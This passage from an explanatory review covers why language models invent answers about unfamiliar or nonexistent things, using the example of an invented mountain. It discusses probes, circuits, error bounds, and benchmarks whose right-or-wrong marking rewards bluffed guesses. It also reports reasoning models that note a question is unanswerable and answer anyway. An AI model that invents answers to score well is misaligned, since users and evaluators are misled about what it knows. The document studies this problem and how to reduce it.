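The hidden state might instead resemble the one for McKinley enough to seem familiar, but not enough for the model to recall a height. That would be closer to the Karpathy case. The known-entity features would suppress abstention, and the model would have to invent a height that is plausible for mountains in general. With a closer resemblance, it could give McKinley's height instead.

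If the name is completely unfamiliar, a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku should decline to answer, because nothing suppresses its default of declining. A model like Bielik might give a height anyway.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by training a probe on famous and obscure mountains, then applying it to names that move gradually away from a real one, such as McKinley, McKinly, McKinlow and McHanlow. They would need to check whether the familiarity score predicts which names get an answer, and whether the model starts giving heights other than McKinley's before it abstains. To test whether familiarity itself makes the model answer, they could then copy the value of the familiarity direction from McKinley into the question about McKinlow. If it does, the model should give a height more often, though not necessarily 20,310 feet.

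## Why does a model answer even when it carries signs that it does not know?

In Jung and Gonen's tests, GPT-OSS 20B usually gave locations for invented things that it would not call real when asked directly. Bielik models described invented athletes even though the models' hidden states marked the names as unfamiliar.

The same sign that a name is unfamiliar can change a model's reply to one question but not to another. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose an unfamiliar name takes 3 points off any reply that treats Mount McKinlow as real. If the question is "Is there a mountain called McKinlow?", "yes" might score 1 point above "no" before the reduction and 2 points below it afterward. If the question is how tall the mountain is, a height might score 5 points above "I don't know" before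 the reduction and 2 points above it afterward, which still makes the height about seven times as probable.

### The commit-abstain margin

These scores are invented, but Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured a real lead of this kind. They looked at a model's scores just before it wrote the first token of its reply, and divided the vocabulary into two sets. One contains 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is:

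Δ(x) = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

The margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the best answering token's probability to the best abstaining token's, so it is positive when the model favours answering and negative when it favours abstaining. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so its best answering token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model's full reply answered or abstained.

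Nguyen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in one set are about unsolved problems or future events. In another, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and in the third, a document needed to work out the answer is missing.

Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and they separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But on average, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen's figure is low partly because its margin favoured abstaining more often overall, including on 45% of the answerable questions, compared with 25% for Gemma.

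None of these questions was built around an invented name, and the margin would need some changes to work for questions that are. "There is no Mount McKinlow" would count as an answer, because its first word, "There", is not one of the 17 tokens. Any reply beginning "Mount McKinlow" would also count as an answer, whether it went on to give a height or to say that the mountain doesn't exist.

In one of the study's examples, a passage about a Scottish election said that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament, but the question asked which party had many key figures return. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The study counts this as a failure to abstain, but the reply corrects the question's mistake and invents nothing.

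### Early build-up and late correction

Each attention head and feed-forward network adds something to the hidden state, so the margin can be written as a sum of their contributions:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ vₖ(x)

Here vₖ is the contribution of component k, and κ collects what remains. A positive v pushes the model towards answering.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter. They selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model and gave each one a gate that could turn it down or switch it off. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from those settings, they tuned the gates again in two separate runs, adding a pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in the other. They labelled a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and "commitment-promoting"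 if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close. Together, these components make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of a model's components.

In all ten models, components that promote answering outnumbered those that promote abstaining over the first 70% of the layers. The running total of their contributions rose towards answering over about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer or to abstain. When the model correctly abstained, the remaining layers pushed the total sharply below zero. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop after that was too small to make it abstain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer because the correction comes late and is too weak to cancel the earlier layers' push towards answering.

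Sometimes a single component contributes most of the margin by which a model favors an answer. Llama 3.2 3B answered "yes" to an open research question about whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The margin for "yes" was 7.94, and one feed-forward network in layer 19 contributed 8.27. Without that contribution, the margin would have been slightly negative.

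The two labels can mislead because the gates depend on how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question. Suppose a component pushes towards abstention on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones. Its contribution to the margin is higher on the answerable questions, so the method would label it commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect to the one their label suggests. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of the test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. The running total doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the better evidence for a late correction.

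Strengthening the components that promote abstention mostly made the models more cautious overall. With the components' output multiplied by up to three, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also abstained on more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%).

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small, separate network to decide whether to abstain, based on the contributions of the circuit's components. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than using the sign of the margin, and it abstained on only 12.7% of the answerable questions. A similar classifier that used components from outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, no better than the margin. An existing detector that reads whole hidden states reached about 79%, so the circuit isn't the only place to find this information.

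These results suggest that a model's components hold information about answerability that is partly lost when their contributions are added together. But the classifier learned from questions that people had labelled as answerable or unanswerable. Its success shows that an outside program can extract the information, but the model itself may not have been able to use it. On two new sets of questions, the gain shrank to 6.9 points.

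### What happens when a model is pushed to refuse?

Kazei also studied the model's hidden state just before the reply begins, then changed that state to see what the model would write. The 784 questions, on science, history, culture and cinema, comprise 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones and 488 about events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure facts, nearly all the questions a model failed would be about recent events, and a probe that had only learned to spot recent dates would seem to detect ignorance.

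Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147, all of them about recent events. It refused none of the obscure questions and got 102 of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on a date in the question than on whether it has the fact, and a question like "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" contains no date.

Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The question alone might be enough to predict this, so Kazei also trained four classifiers without the hidden state. They used the question's words, its subject, simple measurements such as its length, and whether Kazei had classed it as well known, obscure or recent. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the difference was only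 2.2 points, which could be chance.

Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the hidden state towards refusal, once, at the last token of the prompt:

| Push, relative to the hidden state's average length | Replies that opened like a refusal | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

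Qwen's refusals usually begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A strong push almost always made Qwen open this way, but in about two thirds of cases it still answered the question. When asked about Mount McKinlow, for example, it might write "As of 2023, Mount McKinlow is 14,237 feet tall."

Writing the model's opening words for it, without changing its hidden state, also led to refusals about a third of the time. The push therefore seems to work by changing the first token, after which the model continues as it normally would.

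The same direction had little effect on what the model could recall. When Kazei pushed towards refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had answered correctly, the largest push made every reply open like a refusal, but 53% still gave the right answer. Pushing the other way on 30 questions that Qwen had refused turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers and very few into right ones. If Qwen had learned the facts it refused to give, many of the new answers should have been correct. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how a reply begins but not what Qwen knows.

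Gemma 2 2B was easier to change. A push slightly shorter than its hidden state turned 40% of its wrong answers into refusals, while the random pushes Kazei used as a control turned 3–20%. A much larger push turned 87% into refusals but took the hidden state far outside its normal range.

Kazei also searched Qwen's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder. One latent could produce the refusal opening by itself, but no latent clearly marked an upcoming wrong answer. Kazei takes this as a sign that Qwen answers by default and needs something to trigger a refusal, the reverse of Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. The default therefore seems to vary between models, probably because developers train them differently after pretraining. Kazei's experiments used only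 small models, and Qwen3-1.7B graded most of the replies, including its own.

### Wrong answers that resemble recall

A probe can only help if wrong answers look different from correct ones inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that whether they do depends on where the wrong answer comes from. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is wrong but draws on a real connection between Obama and Chicago. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If the model completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it is probably not drawing on anything it learned about her. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

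They sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 unfinished sentences by testing how much each answer depended on the subject's name. They blocked the attention heads from reading the name and compared the next-token distributions with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the block. The divergence is zero if the block changes no probabilities. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The dividing line is a little arbitrary, because many correct answers must also fall below that average, so some "unassociated" errors may still depend somewhat on the subject.

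For Llama, the best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability the model gave its answer did no better than chance on associated errors (0.49). The hidden states for unassociated errors also resembled one another more closely, probably because the wording of the sentence has more influence when the name contributes little.

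The rates of both kinds of error depended on how well known the subject was. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors. For the most viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Since it refused questions with associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly, the result doesn't show that it had learned to recognise associated errors. Even after training on associated errors, Llama refused only 33% of new questions that had led to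 them.

The subjects in this study were all real, but the results suggest that a height given for an invented mountain with an unfamiliar name should usually be an unassociated error, the kind that is easier to detect and train away. If a model gives 20,310 feet for McKinlow because the name resembles McKinley, it is using a fact it has learned. That error might look much like correct recall and be harder to prevent.

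### Does the model know that it does not know?

Researchers disagree about why a model answers when probes find signs that it does not know. Some think the model has enough information to abstain but fails to use it. Others think the information is too weak or incomplete to make the model reliable, however it is used.

The clearest evidence that models fail to act on signs that they do not know comes from models that write out their reasoning. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave Qwen3 models problems that lacked necessary information. One problem was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not before it. In nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, Qwen3-4B's reasoning explicitly included what was wrong with the question. In 42.7% of those cases, the model still gave an unsupported answer.

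Li and Gu then trained the model on the payphone problem alone, adjusting its next-token distributions to match those of a copy instructed to abstain when a question was unanswerable. After ten training steps, the model answered despite its own diagnosis only 4.5% of the time. A probe for unanswerable questions worked about equally well before and after training (AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955), so the training seems to have changed how the model used the information rather than how much it had. The share of answerable questions on which it wrongly abstained rose only slightly, from 0% to 3.2%.

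*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), another study of reasoning models, reported less success. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, raised one Qwen3 model's abstention rate on questions with missing information from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the trained model still noticed the omission more often than it abstained.

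Other studies use probes. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies identified only 45.1% of the hazards. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) used probing to predict whether an image contained enough evidence to answer a question, with an AUROC of about 0.90, but the models answering such questions abstained on only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones.

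These pairs of numbers are not directly comparable, because an AUROC is not the share of cases a model could get right. A model that abstains whenever a signal crosses some threshold will also refuse some questions it should answer. If the signal follows a bell curve of the same width for answerable and unanswerable questions, then a model that refuses 95% of the unanswerable ones will also refuse this share of the answerable ones:

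share refused = Φ(1.645 − √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the signals in this section, the formula gives:

| Signal | AUROC | Good questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Associated errors, Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 83% |
| Commit-abstain margin, average | 0.81 | 66% |
| Evidence in an image | 0.90 | 43% |
| Unassociated errors, Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 33% |
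| Missing information, Qwen3-4B | 0.957 | 22% |
| Medical hazards, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.982 | 9% |

The calculation is rough, but it shows that a signal can look strong and still be too weak for reliable abstention. It also shows that some models use their signal poorly. With an AUROC of 0.90, a model could refuse half of the unanswerable questions while refusing only about 3.5% of the answerable ones. A refusal rate of 11.4% on unanswerable questions is well below half.

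Probes may also partly detect how hard a question is, rather than whether the model knows the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used a very small text model to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer it correctly. The small model reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on five sets of short factual questions, because some subjects and kinds of question are harder than others. On one set, a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89, only about 6 points more than the small model. When the test questions came from different subjects than the training questions, the probe fell to 0.70 and the small model to 0.58. So Llama's hidden states did contain information about its own knowledge, but less than the probe's original score suggested.

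Seo and colleagues make a related objection to tests that use questions such as "What is a happy life?" No amount of learning would give a model a definite answer to such a question, so recognising that it has none takes reading comprehension, not self-knowledge. The same objection applies to the unsolved problems in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and to Li and Gu's payphone problem, where a careful reader can see what is missing. By contrast, nothing in the question "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" shows that the mountain is invented, so a model has to compare the name with what it has learned.

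A model's behaviour alone can't show why it answers either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as questions about properties of non-existent things. The study describes this as a failure to recognise when a question should not be answered, but a model that recognised the problem and answered anyway would produce the same figure. Gemma and Llama models of a comparable size had rates 42.7 and 56.4 percentage points lower, so small models can do much better.

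The strongest evidence that models have enough information to abstain on invented names comes from tests that made abstaining easy, such as Li and Shi's. In Lu and colleagues' tests, small models stopped inventing most of their answers once they were allowed to reply "I don't know". This permission gave them no new facts about the names, so in many of the earlier cases they had probably failed to use information they already had.

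The signs that a model does not know something seem to reflect mostly whether a name is familiar, not whether the thing exists. This distinction matters less for a question about a mountain's height, because a model that has learned nothing about the mountain can't supply the height whether the mountain is invented or just obscure. "I don't know that mountain" is a good reply in both cases. A model needs better information to say that Mount McKinlow doesn't exist. It may also need better information to abstain if the name seems familiar because it resembles McKinley.

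## Why does training leave the habit of guessing in place?

Many models can detect that a name is unfamiliar, and most abstain when the instructions make it easy, yet they often answer anyway. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it has not learned, and that the tests developers use afterwards favour models that keep doing so.

We would expect a base model to answer their birthday question with a date. It is less obvious why DeepSeek-V3 still made up dates after further training, even though the question invited it to abstain.

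### Why pretraining produces false statements

During pretraining, developers adjust the model to lower its cross-entropy loss:

L = average of −log p̂(x)

Here x is a piece of training text and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it. If the training text is all true, it isn't obvious that a low loss must lead to errors. A model can avoid false statements by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting training documents, but either way it predicts new text badly, so its loss is high.

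Kalai and colleagues linked writing text to another task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task come from the true training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if p̂ is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. They proved that:

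err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements whose validity it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability of the statements the model accepts as valid under the model and in the training text.

Consider people whose birthdays the model has never read. Each has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that text about birthdays always gives the date, and that the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the true dates, which are half the statements, so err_iiv is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0:

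err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

If the model instead replied "I don't know" about all these people, it would make no errors. The judge would then accept only "I don't know", which has a probability of 1 under the model and 0 in the training text. That makes δ equal to 1, and the bound drops below zero. So the model can avoid these errors only by departing from the frequencies in its training text.

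Pretraining discourages that departure. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training tends to bring δ close to zero. This argument applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, not only to models that write one token at a time.

### What facts seen only once reveal

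For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derived a second bound from the number of facts that appear exactly once in training. If N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them that are the only example about their subject, then with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015. A base model with δ near zero, asked about people in the same proportions as in the training text, would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a suitable training method could keep the rate to about 20%, so the bound is fairly tight.

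Birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicate how many birthdays are missing from it, even though the model could memorise all the ones that appear. The idea comes from an estimator Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet listed.

The bound is only a minimum, so models can make errors more often for other reasons. Capital cities appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong, as expected. But books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, and models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

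The exact height of an obscure mountain is much like a birthday, because its last digits can't be worked out from anything else about the mountain. The second bound doesn't cover Mount McKinlow, which does not exist, because the bound assumes that every question has one correct answer. But a base model that gives heights for real mountains it has never read about would presumably give one for McKinlow too.

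### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but most tests of the finished model award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right therefore has an expected score of q, compared with 0 for abstaining. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions, with a 1% chance of being right on each, gains ten more points on average than an otherwise identical model that abstains on them.

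Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chat requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions imply 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate by this measure, although it made more than three times as many errors.

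They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error and telling the model so in the question. The expected score of an answer is then:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t, so the model should answer only in that case. The table shows the expected scores for answers with a 1% and an 80% chance of being right.

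| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 1% guess | 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.90 | −1.00 |

Some human exams have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The arithmetic shows which behaviour scores best, but it doesn't explain why any particular model guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, methods and models partly by these scores, a practice that would favour guessing even if nobody intended it. They did not train models under the two kinds of marking and compare the results.

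### Does the argument apply to Mount McKinlow?

No height for Mount McKinlow can be right, so q is 0. Under right-or-wrong marking, an invented height and an abstention both score 0, so the marking gives the model no incentive either way. With any penalty for errors, the invented height scores less than the abstention.

If right-or-wrong marking encourages models to make up heights for mountains that don't exist, it must do so by encouraging guesses about obscure real mountains, which models cannot reliably tell from invented ones. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly.

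Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about the height of a mountain that the model doesn't recognise. Ninety of the mountains are real and ten are invented, but the model can't distinguish them, and its guesses are right for 2% of the real ones. It scores 1.8 points on average if it always guesses and zero if it always abstains. The ten invented mountains don't reduce the advantage of guessing, because a wrong answer scores zero, the same as an abstention.

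The result changes if "I don't know of such a mountain" counts as the correct answer for the invented mountains. Abstaining every time then scores 10 points. With these numbers, abstaining is the better policy once invented mountains make up more than about 2% of the test. Adding a few invented names to ordinary tests could therefore reverse the incentive, at least for models that can't tell them from obscure real ones. A model that could tell them apart would do best by abstaining on the invented mountains and still guessing about the real ones.

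PhantomBench and *HalluLens* count it as a success when a model declines to answer a question about an invented name. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests have little effect while the main ones still reward guessing.

### What models learn from unfamiliar examples

Developers usually begin the later training with fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers. Some researchers had suspected that this teaches models to make things up. If an example relies on a fact that the base model never learned, it trains the model to give an answer it has no basis for.

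Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten prompts, with either greedy decoding or sampling. For example, the model placed Benedict in Louisiana or New Mexico when the recorded answer was Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

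The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and it did worse on new questions. A simple formula described the accuracy well, in percentage points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that were known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that were unknown and learned)

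Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy even on facts that the base model had always recalled. Accuracy on those was 95.6% if training stopped early but only 55.8% after 50 passes. This may be because newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, an effect found in work that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites.

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy on real facts and avoided made-up ones because these might behave differently. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model will state a height for Mount McKinlow or abstain.

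Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to that question. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of a set of trivia questions:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
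- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed without regard to familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

A second experiment used multiple-choice questions. When the answers to the unfamiliar training examples were always B or C, the model favoured B and C on unfamiliar test questions too. Kang and colleagues explain both results as a "blind guess". A model that can't work out the individual answers can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples:

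blind guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, answer i)

The sum includes only the unfamiliar examples, so P depends on their answers and not on the question. If fine-tuning included the heights of many mountains unfamiliar to the base model, the blind guess for McKinlow would be a typical mountain height. If the answers in those examples were "I don't know", the blind guess would be the same. Kang and colleagues tested trivia questions but not invented mountains, so this example extends their finding to a case they did not test.

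They also tried reinforcement learning, giving the model 2 points for a correct answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained more often if it lost none. The first scheme treats errors and abstentions alike, as right-or-wrong marking does, so the result is direct evidence that training with such a reward can teach a model to guess.

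Many chatbots are trained with rewards from another trained model, called a reward model, which can also make mistakes on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which every unfamiliar example had a correct answer, and it then tended to rate any answer to an unfamiliar question as correct. A reward model like this could give a high score to an invented height for McKinlow.

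### How Meta trained Llama 3 to abstain

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta applied the idea that later training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add new facts. Meta used Llama 3 itself for most of the steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining text and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
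3. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage, and whether it is informative.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as a training example.

The method targets questions on which the model confidently makes things up, but every training question comes from an existing passage, so it has an answer. If the training also leads Llama 3 to abstain on the invented Mount McKinlow, that is because the name resembles the obscure real ones it learned to refuse. The resemblance between invented and rare names would then help prevent hallucination.

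Llama 3.1 8B, a model in this family, tends not to answer questions about real things as well as invented ones. This fits that explanation, though other parts of Meta's training may have contributed.

### Do penalties for errors work?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a stated penalty. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

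The table gives the average score per question, where 1 is perfect. The first two columns use ordinary right-or-wrong marking. In the last two, the question included a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Stated penalty | Stated penalty with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
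| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score under the penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduces errors. Even without the check, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score under the penalty from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

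These experiments changed only the prompt, as did *I-CALM* (2026), which stated the payoffs along with norms about humility and truthfulness. Training a model to follow a stated penalty has been harder. In an earlier attempt, Wu and colleagues trained a model with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for an error, and gave the target p in the prompt. The model hallucinated about equally often whatever the target was.

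He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a step in the training method. The method samples a group of replies to each question and converts each reply's reward R into a training signal:

signal = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half abstain. The penalty for an error is 1 point with a target of 0.5 and 9 points with a target of 0.9. But after the division, the signal is −1 for every wrong reply and +1 for every abstention in both cases, so it no longer reflects the size of the penalty. Because most groups contained only one or two different rewards, the model received little information about what the target meant.

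He and colleagues removed the division. This let the largest penalties destabilise training, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. These figures are averages over eight tests, including mathematics and science.

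Obscure facts remained difficult. The larger, 30-billion-parameter model answered only 8.3% of the questions in a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA correctly when it had to answer them all. He and colleagues scored it across ten targets with a measure that gives 0 for always abstaining. The model trained with penalties scored −0.132, and one trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards scored −0.309. The penalties therefore removed more than half of the shortfall, but the model still answered many questions when it should have abstained.

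They suggest that the model mostly lacks the facts on such questions, so it has little to separate into answerable and unanswerable. But a model that lacks nearly all the facts could get close to 0 by abstaining nearly every time. McKinlow is the extreme case of this problem, because abstaining is right at every target above zero, but He and colleagues did not test invented names.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

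Two mathematical results have led people to say that language models will always hallucinate. One is the bound for base models. The other is from Xu and colleagues (2024), who used the theory of computation to show that for some possible sets of correct answers, every language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the second result but argue that it has little practical importance. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, infinitely many questions are longer than a million words, but people almost never ask them.

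This doesn't refute the bound for base models. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude an earlier version of it, by Kalai and Vempala, from their scope. They consider what sufficient data would make possible, while the bound concerns facts that the available data don't cover. More data can lower the bound if it repeats the facts that people ask about. But no training text could list every mountain name that someone might invent, so a model would have to learn a general rule for abstaining on names it doesn't know.

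Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would predict ordinary text poorly, but a chatbot doesn't have to predict text well. The bound therefore explains why the habit of guessing begins, but it doesn't make the habit unavoidable in a finished chatbot.

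A model doesn't need to know everything to avoid inventing answers. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer, but that a model can still decline to answer those. Web search doesn't solve the problem, because when a search finds nothing about McKinlow, right-or-wrong marking still gives the model no credit for saying so.

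### Is "guess" the right word?

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam, and the comparison fits some of the behaviour well. GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of SimpleQA questions when they asked in the ordinary way, and 98.5% when they told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. The model had evidently held back many answers that it could give when asked to guess.

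The word "guess" suggests a more deliberate gamble than the evidence supports, because a person who guesses is usually aware of being unsure. The models that kept answering under penalties of 3 and 9 behaved as if their answers were more likely to be right than they were. They may have misjudged their chances or failed to apply the rule.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. A model can, for example, repeat a common misconception every time it is asked.

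The word "guess" best fits answers that vary between attempts or depend on the stated stakes. Even for those answers, the word can mislead when applied to a base model, because a base model has no test to pass.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Telling GPT-5-mini to guess instead of abstaining raised its correct answers from 16.0% to 21.8% of the questions, and its errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. About 9% of the extra answers were right, which is a rough estimate of how often a model withholds a correct answer when it abstains. The extra answers would be worth having only if a correct answer did nearly ten times as much good as an error does harm.

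That may be true for someone looking for ideas to check, but not for a pilot planning a route over mountains. Kalai and colleagues similarly compare a made-up acronym with a false claim about how many people a lift can carry. No single threshold suits every user, so they want the question to state it. They concede that people rarely state a threshold in real conversations, so a chatbot usually has to estimate the stakes.

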